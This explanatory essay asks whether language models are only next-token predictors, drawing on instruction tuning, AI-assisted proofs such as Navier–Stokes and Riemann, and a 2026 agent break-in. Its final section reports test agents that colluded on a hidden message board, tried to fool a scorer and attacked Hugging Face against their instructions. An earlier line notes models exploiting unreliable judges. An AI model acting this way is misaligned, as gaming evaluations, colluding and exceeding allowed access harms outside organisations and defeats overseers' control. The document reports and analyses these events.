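The example illustrates well what instruction tuning does, but it is weaker evidence for Piper's further claim that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in these systems comes from training after pretraining. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is, as she admits, tiny by current standards, so her comparison mixes the effect of later training with the effect of size. DeepSeek's experiment separates the two. Its base model, prompted only with a template indicating that an answer should follow, already solved 15.6% of a hard mathematics exam.

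Piper also asked a chatbot for grammatical text that would be as surprising as possible, and it produced some. She asked how a model that can only produce the most likely next token could produce unlikely ones. A critic can easily reply that surprising text is the likely continuation of a request for it.

Her last argument was based on what the systems do. Claude had found and installed GPT-2 for her in five minutes, and in another window it was writing a modification for a video game. When the game crashed, Claude found her screenshot of the error message, diagnosed the fault and fixed it. These examples count against Harper's view that the models aren't smart in any recognisable sense, but they don't show how the models work.

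### The readers' objection

One of Piper's readers replied that Harper was right and that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage of production. The reader wrote that later training and the company's hidden instructions shift the predictions, but that almost all the information in the model was already there. On this view, people feel they are talking to someone because the companies work to create that impression.

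Reinforcement learning probably gave DeepSeek's R1-Zero little new information about the world. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that training scored each attempt 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The scores for R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would fit in a file of about 0.7 megabytes, the size of a novel. That is too little to teach a model much history or chemistry. Almost all of R1-Zero's knowledge of the world came from the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining.

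Yet those verdicts raised the model's score from 15.6% to 77.9%. The amount of information a stage of training adds is a poor measure of how much it changes what the model can do. Someone who already knows the algebra in a textbook may do much better in an exam after a little advice, such as to check each answer before moving on.

The reader's objection is therefore closer to Piper's article than it appears. The reader describes where the model's knowledge comes from and how it delivers its output, while Piper describes how it behaves. Neither description shows whether the model understands, and Harper had based his conclusion about understanding on a description of the output.

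### Alexander on levels of optimisation

Scott Alexander thought Piper had described the later training well, but noted that her commenters saw it as extra layers on a machine that still basically runs on next-token prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, he instead argues that the phrase "next-token predictor" confuses what a process selected a system for with how the system works. He describes both people and language models as having several levels, which the table compares.

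| Level | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| What designs the learner, and for what | Evolution, for survival and reproduction | A company, for profit |
| What the learner practises | Predicting the next sense impression | Predicting the next token |
| What it acquires in this way | Knowledge of tigers, methods for doing sums | Something like a model of the world |
| How it stores this | Patterns among neurons, such as the doughnut-shaped ones that track location | Patterns among activations, such as the curve on which Claude counts characters in a line |

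The second row relies on predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts the connections between its neurons when the prediction is wrong. Someone who meets a tiger can better predict what they will see and hear next if they know that tigers pounce, so learning to predict teaches facts about tigers.

Alexander's main comparison is with evolution, which selected human brains for their effect on survival and reproduction. People doing a sum think about carrying the one, and not even indirectly about reproduction. A monk who takes a vow of celibacy uses a brain that evolved for reproduction to decide against it. In the same way, pretraining selects a network for predicting tokens, but the network's calculations needn't be hunches about which word tends to follow which. Alexander supports this with Anthropic's study of line breaks,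 in which a model whose only task was to predict a token did so by measuring the space left on the line.

*A.I. Isn't People*, a post in the newsletter Today in Tabs, is a good example of the confusion he means. It argues that language models aren't black boxes, because Karpathy has written a complete one in 200 lines of Python. Those lines specify how to train a network and how to run it (the second row of the table). They don't specify what the fitted parameters will compute, and researchers who had every parameter of Othello-GPT still couldn't fully explain how it chose its moves.

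### Testing the comparison with the brain

Alexander calls the brain's prediction a close but not exact counterpart to a model's. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that most theories of predictive coding don't claim it as the whole of human thought, and may apply mainly to the senses. Something else is probably involved, since a creature that cared only about predicting its senses could do so perfectly by staying in a dark, silent room, while people get hungry and go out. Another commenter believed that people do important things besides predicting, and that developers will have to identify these and build them into training, but admitted that he couldn't prove it.

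Brains and models also differ in how they get their data. A baby who pushes a cup off a table sees it fall, so its predictions are partly about the results of its own actions. A model in pretraining predicts text that its own output doesn't affect. Reinforcement learning narrows this gap slightly, because R1-Zero got feedback on its own output, though only as a score for each finished answer. A person also keeps learning throughout life, while a model's parameters stay fixed after training, and only the text in its context changes during a conversation.

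These differences may matter a great deal for what models can do, but Alexander's argument can survive most of them. He needs only one case in which a process that selects for something narrow produces a thinker, and evolution is one, whatever turns out to be true of predictive coding. The critic inferred from the training goal that models don't think, and the human case shows that this inference is unreliable.

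It doesn't follow that language models think. Evolution also selected oysters for survival and reproduction, and oysters can't do arithmetic. A training goal is equally poor evidence for and against understanding. One of Alexander's commenters read the post as removing a bad argument without settling whether models are intelligent or conscious. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) makes a separate case that models do think. He begins by arguing that thinking mostly doesn't depend on consciousness, and he doesn't claim that there is anything it feels like to be an AI.

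Alexander's argument also doesn't answer Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment. They held that text lacks any link to the things it describes, an objection to the data that would apply to any training goal. A reply has to address what the data contain, and grading 16 attempts at an equation adds only a little information about physical objects such as coconuts or rope.

### What survives of the mechanism claim

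The claim is still literally true, because a finished chatbot produces its text one token at a time. McGoldrick grants this, and reinforcement learning does not change it.

The word "predictor" fits a model less well after reinforcement learning. A base model's probabilities are forecasts that can be checked against the next token of a real document, but R1-Zero's probabilities after reinforcement learning don't forecast any document. If R1-Zero is said to predict the token that leads to the solution, "predict" means "choose". McGoldrick illustrates this with two imaginary chess programs. One has studied grandmasters' games and plays the move a grandmaster would most likely make, so "next-move predictor" suits it. The other has explored every possible game and plays the move most likely to win, so the name would be odd for it. R1-Zero is somewhere between the two, because it started from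 human text and then practised solving problems.

Calling a model a next-token predictor doesn't explain most of what people want to know. In *Séb Krier needs to rethink* (New Savanna, 2026), Bill Benzon compares it to explaining a cathedral by how masons lay one block on another, which is accurate but doesn't account for flying buttresses. He gave Claude a fairy tale about a princess called Aurora who calms a dragon by singing, and asked for a similar story about "XP-708-DQ". Claude made the hero a maintenance android, the dragon a rogue warship and the song a diagnostic signal, but kept the five paragraphs and the order of events. Claude produced the story one token at a time, but that doesn't explain how the whole story changed to suit a name. Benzon says that nobody knows what the missing explanation is, and he doubts that prediction can recover all the structure of human thought.

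The claim is still useful for anticipating certain mistakes. One of Alexander's commenters argued that people who want to know whether a citation, link or court case exists should assume that the model is producing text that might plausibly have appeared in its training data, rather than answering truthfully. Piper recommends expecting the model to do whatever a very smart, very motivated person would do on almost any computer task. There is evidence for both rules, and which one applies may depend on whether training included a way to check the model's answers. DeepSeek could reward R1-Zero for correct sums because a program can check them. For writing and other tasks without a reliable check, DeepSeek relied on examples from people and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, because a model that trains for long against an unreliable judge learns to exploit it. Programs can also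 look up citations, so a developer could train against invented ones, but it is much harder to write a program that recognises a fair summary or good advice.

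## 2023 to 2026: whether language models have produced new results

Exams and puzzles have known answers, so even a perfect score on them doesn't test the part of the ceiling claim that says a language model can't produce new results. Testing that part means looking for results nobody had before, and the answer depends on what counts as new.

A text can be new merely because the training data doesn't contain it. Even the table of word counts built from "I am Sam" can produce such a text, "I am Sam I am", so larger models clearly can too. A result can also be new because nobody knew it. Some new results are important as well, because experts had wanted them for years or can now do things they couldn't do before.

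A result refutes the ceiling claim if no one knew it before, however dull it is, because the model's output has then gone beyond what its sources contained. Many critics have a more demanding standard. They claim that a model will never discover anything that matters, and a dull discovery doesn't refute that. People or other software contributed to every result described below, so it also matters who did the work.

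### Programs that guess and programs that check

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, described in *Nature* in December 2023, found a larger cap set than any previously known for one case of the problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, that contains no line. Three lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be for each *n*. The card game Set is the case *n* = 4, where the largest collection of cards without a "set" has 20 cards. For *n* = 8, the largest known cap set had 496 lists before FunSearch found one with 512.

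FunSearch paired a language model with an ordinary scoring program. The language model wrote short pieces of code that ranked the lists. The scoring program built a cap set by following that ranking, measured its size and threw out code that didn't run. The best attempts went into the next prompt for the language model to improve on, and it made about a million attempts in all. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring program.

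Anyone can check the answer. Any two lists determine exactly one third list that completes a line, so a computer only has to go through the 130,816 pairs in the collection and confirm that the third list is not in the collection. No training text contained this cap set, because nobody knew it existed.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, used the company's Gemini models to rewrite longer programs under the same kind of test. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) takes 64 multiplications by the school method and 49 by a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. Google DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open problems and reported that it matched the best known answer on about three quarters and beat it on about a fifth.

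These systems can only work on a problem if someone can write a program that scores each guess. This is possible for problems about cap sets and matrices, but most questions in mathematics require a proof, and no simple program can measure whether one partial proof is slightly better than another.

### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Britain, lists on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed, and the executive deleted the announcement. Finding an obscure paper is useful, but it isn't a new result in the sense relevant to the ceiling claim.

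The Fields Medal-winning Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) that people could at first laugh off such claims, but that by May 2026 he no longer could, because language models had solved several Erdős problems. He had also given ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some open problems in number theory, and in under two hours it substantially improved a known bound, a proven limit on how large or small a quantity can be.

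Gowers says he contributed no serious mathematics and did nothing clever with the prompts. He judged the result to be at the level of "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD", as quoted in Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026). One of the junior researchers involved called the model's key idea "completely original", according to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*. This is good evidence, since Gowers is an expert judge and doesn't sell chatbots. But it is one success, which he chose to write about, on a question that people had already posed and partly answered.

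The results were also modest. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026) found that some were comparable to discoveries in professional journals, but that none was a "world-beating breakthrough". Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared people and models to workers digging a tunnel together, one with a shovel and the other with a pickaxe.

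That assessment was soon out of date. On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* recounts that in July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture.

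Gowers then raised a more precise doubt in a blog post of 12 August, described in The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. He distinguished proofs, which must cover every case, from counterexamples, which are single objects that break a rule. Someone looking for a counterexample can guess as often as they like. FunSearch's cap set isn't a counterexample, but it is also a single object that a program can check. So a critic could still hold in August that language models are good at guessing objects and poor at general argument.

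### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν measures the fluid's internal friction and f is any outside force on the fluid. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that the fluid can't be squeezed into a smaller volume. The term (u·∇)u makes the motion feed back on itself, so small swirls can strengthen. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can blow up, meaning that it reaches infinite speed in a finite time. Real water can't reach infinite speed, so a blow-up would show that the equations sometimes stop describing the fluid.

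In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official problem statement allows four kinds of answer, two of which require proving a blow-up and allow a smooth outside force.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a blow-up with such a force. Hours earlier Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had released a related result for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction (ν = 0). The table shows who has claimed what since then.

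| Equations | Blow-up with an outside force | Blow-up with no outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | Alpöge and Buckmaster, September | OpenAI, September; Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, November |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, September | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November |

OpenAI had begun on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It set an unreleased model to work on all six open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." About 100 agents running the model and exchanging messages started on the Euler equations and found a blow-up after about 50 hours. OpenAI then used as many as 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and they had a proof 88 hours after the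 start.

According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens for this problem alone, roughly a hundred times the billion words that Sutskever estimated a person hears in a lifetime. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that company representatives told reporters a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the six Millennium problems the model tried. It did not announce a solution to P versus NP, which Scott Alexander had used in 2019 to imagine what a perfect predictor could prove.

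### What the computer check covers

Mathematicians accepted OpenAI's result faster than they normally accept a long proof because it came with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against the axioms of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes Lean as an older, completely literal kind of computing. If a language model writes a plausible step that doesn't follow, Lean will reject it.

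But Lean checks only the proof written in Lean. OpenAI also published a paper in ordinary mathematical English, and *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared it with the Lean code. OpenAI's paper sometimes states more than the code proves, for instance in an estimate in Lemma 8.6, so the computer check doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is right. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI said its models may have produced two different proofs.

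The mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to learn how the blow-up works, because Lean has not verified the version they can read. But it doesn't weaken the evidence against the ceiling claim, since one correct proof is enough.

The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to have won general acceptance. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize.

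### The dispute over Alpöge and Buckmaster's work

Alpöge and Buckmaster had worked on fluid equations for nearly a year, with heavy use of Claude and of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. They reached their main result on 15 August and checked it in Lean a week later. Buckmaster called the machine-written proof "AI slop" and wanted to rewrite it before publishing. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) gives this timeline, based on Buckmaster's public statement. When he learned that OpenAI was working on a similar problem, he asked whether its model had trained on his Codex sessions, which held all the pair's drafts. He says OpenAI told him that the model hadn't looked up user data, but that the company didn't answer his question about training.

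OpenAI said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It thought it unlikely, but couldn't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the company later said that an internal investigation had excluded any influence, "including through training". Outsiders can't check this. Buckmaster also says that OpenAI pressed him to leave Alpöge, who works for a competitor, off a joint publication. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher he named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

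Even if Buckmaster's whole account is true, his drafts can't explain everything OpenAI's agents did. The pair had proved a blow-up for Euler with an outside force. OpenAI's agents proved one without a force, which is harder, and then one for Navier–Stokes, which the pair had not yet reached. The agents may still have benefited from knowing roughly where to look. OpenAI also learned from the rumour that the problem might be within reach, which is useful to know when deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on it.

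Alpöge and Buckmaster's general approach was also public. Tao (2026) traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a blow-up in stages. They add small, rapid ripples to an existing flow, and the larger flow amplifies the ripples exponentially until they dominate it, just in time for the next stage. OpenAI's model could have learned of this approach from published papers. Tao adds that the pair's arguments contain significant input from AI, so their result is evidence of what language models can contribute.

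Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that 25 Fields Medallists signed a letter on 11 September criticising the AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and the passing on of mathematical understanding. Tao similarly worried, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, that the companies produce answers without insight and seldom disclose failed approaches, which often lead to later discoveries. Without a record of the failures, it is also impossible to say how often such a system succeeds.

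In November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force, which is the version most mathematicians study. The proof depends on a numerical data file that they hadn't released with it, so at the end of November nobody outside the team could fully check it. Their Euler result without a force is better supported, because they and Coiculescu have written a human-readable proof and formalised it in Lean.

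### Hundreds of results and one withheld proof

In October, a month after its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results and reports that mathematicians call the release "The Drop". CzechCrunch reports that experts had found defects in some of the proofs OpenAI had published in Lean, because the code either didn't state the intended problem or relied on non-standard assumptions. The release is still strong evidence that OpenAI's models produce new results in quantity, but nobody can yet say how many are correct or how many matter.

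On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a rotating needle can sweep out, from three dimensions to any number. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. OpenAI published the model's output for these two.

The company at first published nothing about the third result. It concerned the half of another Millennium problem that asks for a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI said it was satisfied and released about a million lines of Lean code. The committee had checked that the code stated the right problem. The 1,147-page written proof was still private, and the committee said it didn't claim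 to understand it fully.

The proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint (*AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*) that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. He called the proof a "very important milestone", but he expects the other half of the problem to take much longer because nobody has done similar groundwork for it. If he is right, the model did an enormous amount of work on an approach that a person had found, which is the kind of result a critic would expect.

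### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough values of *s* is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend by other formulas to nearly all complex numbers, numbers that one can picture as points on a plane. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every point where the function equals zero lies on a single vertical line, where the real part of *s* is 1/2. The position of the zeros controls how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. Computers had already checked trillions of zeros, but no number of examples can settle a claim about infinitely many. It therefore needed a proof of the kind Gowers had in mind in August.

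Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code exactly matches Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as 98 or 99% certain that the proof is correct.

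Some critics found it easier to believe that the proof was wrong. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* describes how accounts with large followings spread a self-described physics student's claim that she had found a possibly fatal flaw on the day of the announcement. She repeated the claim after the certification, but the experts' checks have held up. The critics had reason to be suspicious, since Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock exchange the day before the announcement and stood to gain from the publicity. But the timing doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, and Alpöge said the cynical reading of it was mistaken.

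Alpöge and Claude worked on the problem for six weeks. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version that he already understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". Among other things, Claude found the right length for a chain of operations called theta lifts, a central step in the argument. Alpöge says that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He also called the code "full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler route.

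The Clay institute hasn't decided whether to award him the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Recombination, search and borrowed labour

Richard Seymour made the critics' case in a *Jacobin* article that Internazionale summarises. He argued that OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes only after working from Buckmaster and Alpöge's results, that nobody had peer-reviewed the proof and that the Clay Institute still regarded the problem as unsolved. He concluded that the announcement credited AI with abilities well beyond those it had shown. This combines the ceiling claim with the hype claim.

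OpenAI denies having worked from the pair's results, and there is no public evidence that it did. A Lean check is in one respect stricter than peer review, since a referee can overlook a gap that Lean's kernel would reject. The Clay institute's rules explain its silence on the prize, and it had said in September that the problem was apparently settled. Seymour's argument is stronger as a complaint about credit, because a press release about 10,000 agents plays down the decades of human mathematics they drew on.

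But if using earlier work disqualifies a discovery, it also disqualifies Alpöge and Buckmaster's, which developed an approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had spent years on. Balaban also had teachers and predecessors. Mathematicians usually combine known methods in ways nobody has tried, and they call a result new if nobody knew it before. A critic who wants a stricter standard for machines has to name a kind of originality that most published mathematics has and these proofs lack.

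Tao suggested one in a March interview that Understanding AI quotes. He said mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect its proof to require a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between seemingly unrelated fields. It is unknown whether Alpöge's proof contains either. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the three November results by how well people had "digested" them and put the Riemann proof last.

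Critics also say that the models merely search. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto has offered the image of a library that holds every possible book, and the number theorist Frank Calegari borrowed it to defend Alpöge, who had found the volume with the proof and taken it off the shelf. A critic could use the same image to deny that the model created anything, but nearly all the difficulty lies in finding the volume. If a program is 50 tokens long and each token has only ten plausible options, there are 10⁵⁰ possible programs, and FunSearch's million attempts would cover one part in 10⁴⁴ of them. A blind search would have failed, so the language model had to propose good candidates, and the checker only selected which ones to keep. Whether this is called search or thought, it has found results that people had looked for and missed.

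The argument that these results depended on human labour is the most persuasive of the three. People chose every one of the problems, so none of these cases shows a model deciding by itself that a question was worth asking. The cap set result also needed a human-written scoring program, the Yang–Mills proof needed Balaban's work, and the Riemann proof needed Alpöge's judgement about where to start. The Navier–Stokes result needed the least help during the work, though it followed a rumour and a published line of research.

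### Which versions of the ceiling claim have failed

In 2023, FunSearch's cap set refuted the claim that a language model can't contribute to a result unknown to anyone. Critics could still reply that a model needs a program to score its guesses. Gowers's experiment counts against that, because nobody wrote a scoring program for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. In November, the Riemann proof refuted the claim that models can find examples but can't prove general statements, since it covers infinitely many zeros. The Navier–Stokes result had already refuted the claim that a model's discoveries would never matter to experts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by a significant margin the most important proof an AI model had reached, if it survived further scrutiny.

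It is harder to say whether a model has exceeded its human sources. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, at least one person could do what Claude and Alpöge did, though few others could. But Claude outpaced a strong number theorist within six weeks, and it is no longer tenable to claim that, in mathematics, a text predictor is always a weaker copy of the people it learned from.

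Two versions of the critique survive. The first is that models don't originate the concepts or questions that open up a field. Mathematicians will know more about that when they have understood the proofs. Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it "completely outrageous" to release a proof one doesn't understand, and Maynard said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. The second is that the successes won't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Chemists have no equivalent of Lean and must test each proposed drug or material in a laboratory, so a model that proposes a thousand wrong ideas for every right one is much less useful to them.

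Forecasters had underestimated the pace. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%, and that Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky called that problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Understanding AI treats his alarm as serious but possibly mistaken, since a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, expects people working with an AI system to make a discovery by April 2027 that will later win a Nobel Prize. Nobel committees often wait decades, so his prediction may take a long time to check.

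## 2026: agents that broke into real systems, and whether danger requires understanding

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company where developers store and share AI models and data. Their commands took effect immediately on Hugging Face's computers. By contrast, when other OpenAI agents wrote a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem that September, people and a proof checker could examine it before anyone relied on it. Critics who hold that a language model has no aims of its own and people who expect advanced AI to be dangerous both treated the break-in as evidence for their side.

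### How a text predictor comes to act

By itself, a language model can only turn a context into a list of probabilities. Engineers make it an agent by adding a harness, the kind of program that connected Astra to ARC Prize's games. Suppose a user asks which files in a folder mention a customer called Novak.

1. The model writes, one token at a time, a command that searches the folder for "Novak", in a format the harness recognises.
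2. The harness runs the command on a computer.
3. The computer returns some text, perhaps three file names or an error message, and the harness adds it to the end of the context.
4. The harness runs the model again on the longer context, and the model writes another command or an answer.

Each round therefore starts from

new context = old context + command + result

The model's parameters don't change while the loop runs, but the results of its commands come from outside the model and affect what it writes next. An error message can lead it to try something else. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors doesn't include this kind of correction. An agent can also save notes in a file and read them later.

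Developers usually run an agent's commands in a sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an isolated virtual computer that restricts what the model's code can do. If the sandbox fails, the commands can affect whatever the computer can reach, whether or not the model understands what it is affecting.

Some critics had begun to adapt their view of language models before the break-in. In February, Salvaggio described agents as parrots stacked into a "stochastic flock" in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (2026). He argued that people who are tempted to see thought behind fluent text will now see it behind code as well. He also accepted that the products had improved, and held that critics can discuss what models shouldn't do without denying what they can do.

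### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well an agent can attack software. Each task identifies a weakness in a program, which the agent has to use to obtain a secret string. To find out what its models could do, the company ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended the agents to work separately.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
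|---|---|
| May and June | Agents in training start leaving messages for one another, and an OpenAI team notices some of this in late May |
| 5 July | Security staff respond to an outage that the agents caused, and their repairs happen to wipe the messages |
| 8 July | Agents taking the ExploitGym test set up a new message board |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
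| 19 to 21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it discloses its part |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events of 7 to 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it, and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting.

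The message board began with one agent asking for help with an impossible task. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

The agents were trying to pass the test. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs can't be attacked through the named weakness, and agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon found a way to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks. But their instructions allowed only the named weakness, and after reading a paper about the test they concluded that the scoring software would check their method too. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to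 learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the group's research on cheating to be useful and were inclined to help other agents. One agent quoted by OpenAI had written that it shouldn't harm real systems, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from copying private data. Early accounts had made the agents sound oblivious. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts support the second remark better than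 the first.

A model's written reasoning isn't always a true account of what it computes, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its own addition showed. The agents' reasoning is better evidence than that explanation, because they wrote it before acting and other agents acted on the resulting messages. Another weakness of the investigation is that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, which were too numerous for people to read in six days, even though copies of Sol had joined the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out.

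People at OpenAI also made mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning, but wasn't running it on this test. The company estimates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

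Other companies had similar failures. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

### Whether the agents had aims

Richard Seymour took a similar view of the break-in in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), the article in which he dismissed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. He argues that a language model, like a thermostat, has no internal goals, and that it is a fixed function with no inner life and no active persistence over time. Researchers may find it convenient to say that the model has a goal, because this predicts its output, but in his view the goal is only a regularity they have observed. He accuses people who fear AI of treating this convenient description as a real goal that causes things and gives rise to further goals, such as self-preservation. He thinks the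 "criti-hype" about extinction exploits this mistake.

According to Internazionale, Seymour sees no rebellion in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had connected the programs to tools and loosened their restrictions, and the programs did what they had been set up to do. Doctorow (2026), in *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, likewise denied that the AI had "gone rogue". Notes from the Circus' *Depth, Not Kind* described the events as a system trying to reach a score through any moves the rules left open, and found no step that required anyone to want anything.

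The programs did what OpenAI had trained them to do, but they broke its instructions, which ruled out every route except the named weakness. The company found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that training had reinforced it. Warners can accept Seymour's description with this qualification, because they fear that a developer who rewards success will get a system that pursues it in ways the developer didn't choose.

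The thermostat comparison also leaves out much of what happened. If somebody disconnects the boiler, a thermostat doesn't look for another source of heat. The agents tried one approach after another, going from seeking a good score to seeking information about the scorer, and then access to Hugging Face. Each new aim served the one before it, so no inner life was needed to produce it. A reader of Cotra's article about the incident similarly suggested that communicating and hiding information can become useful ways to complete a task.

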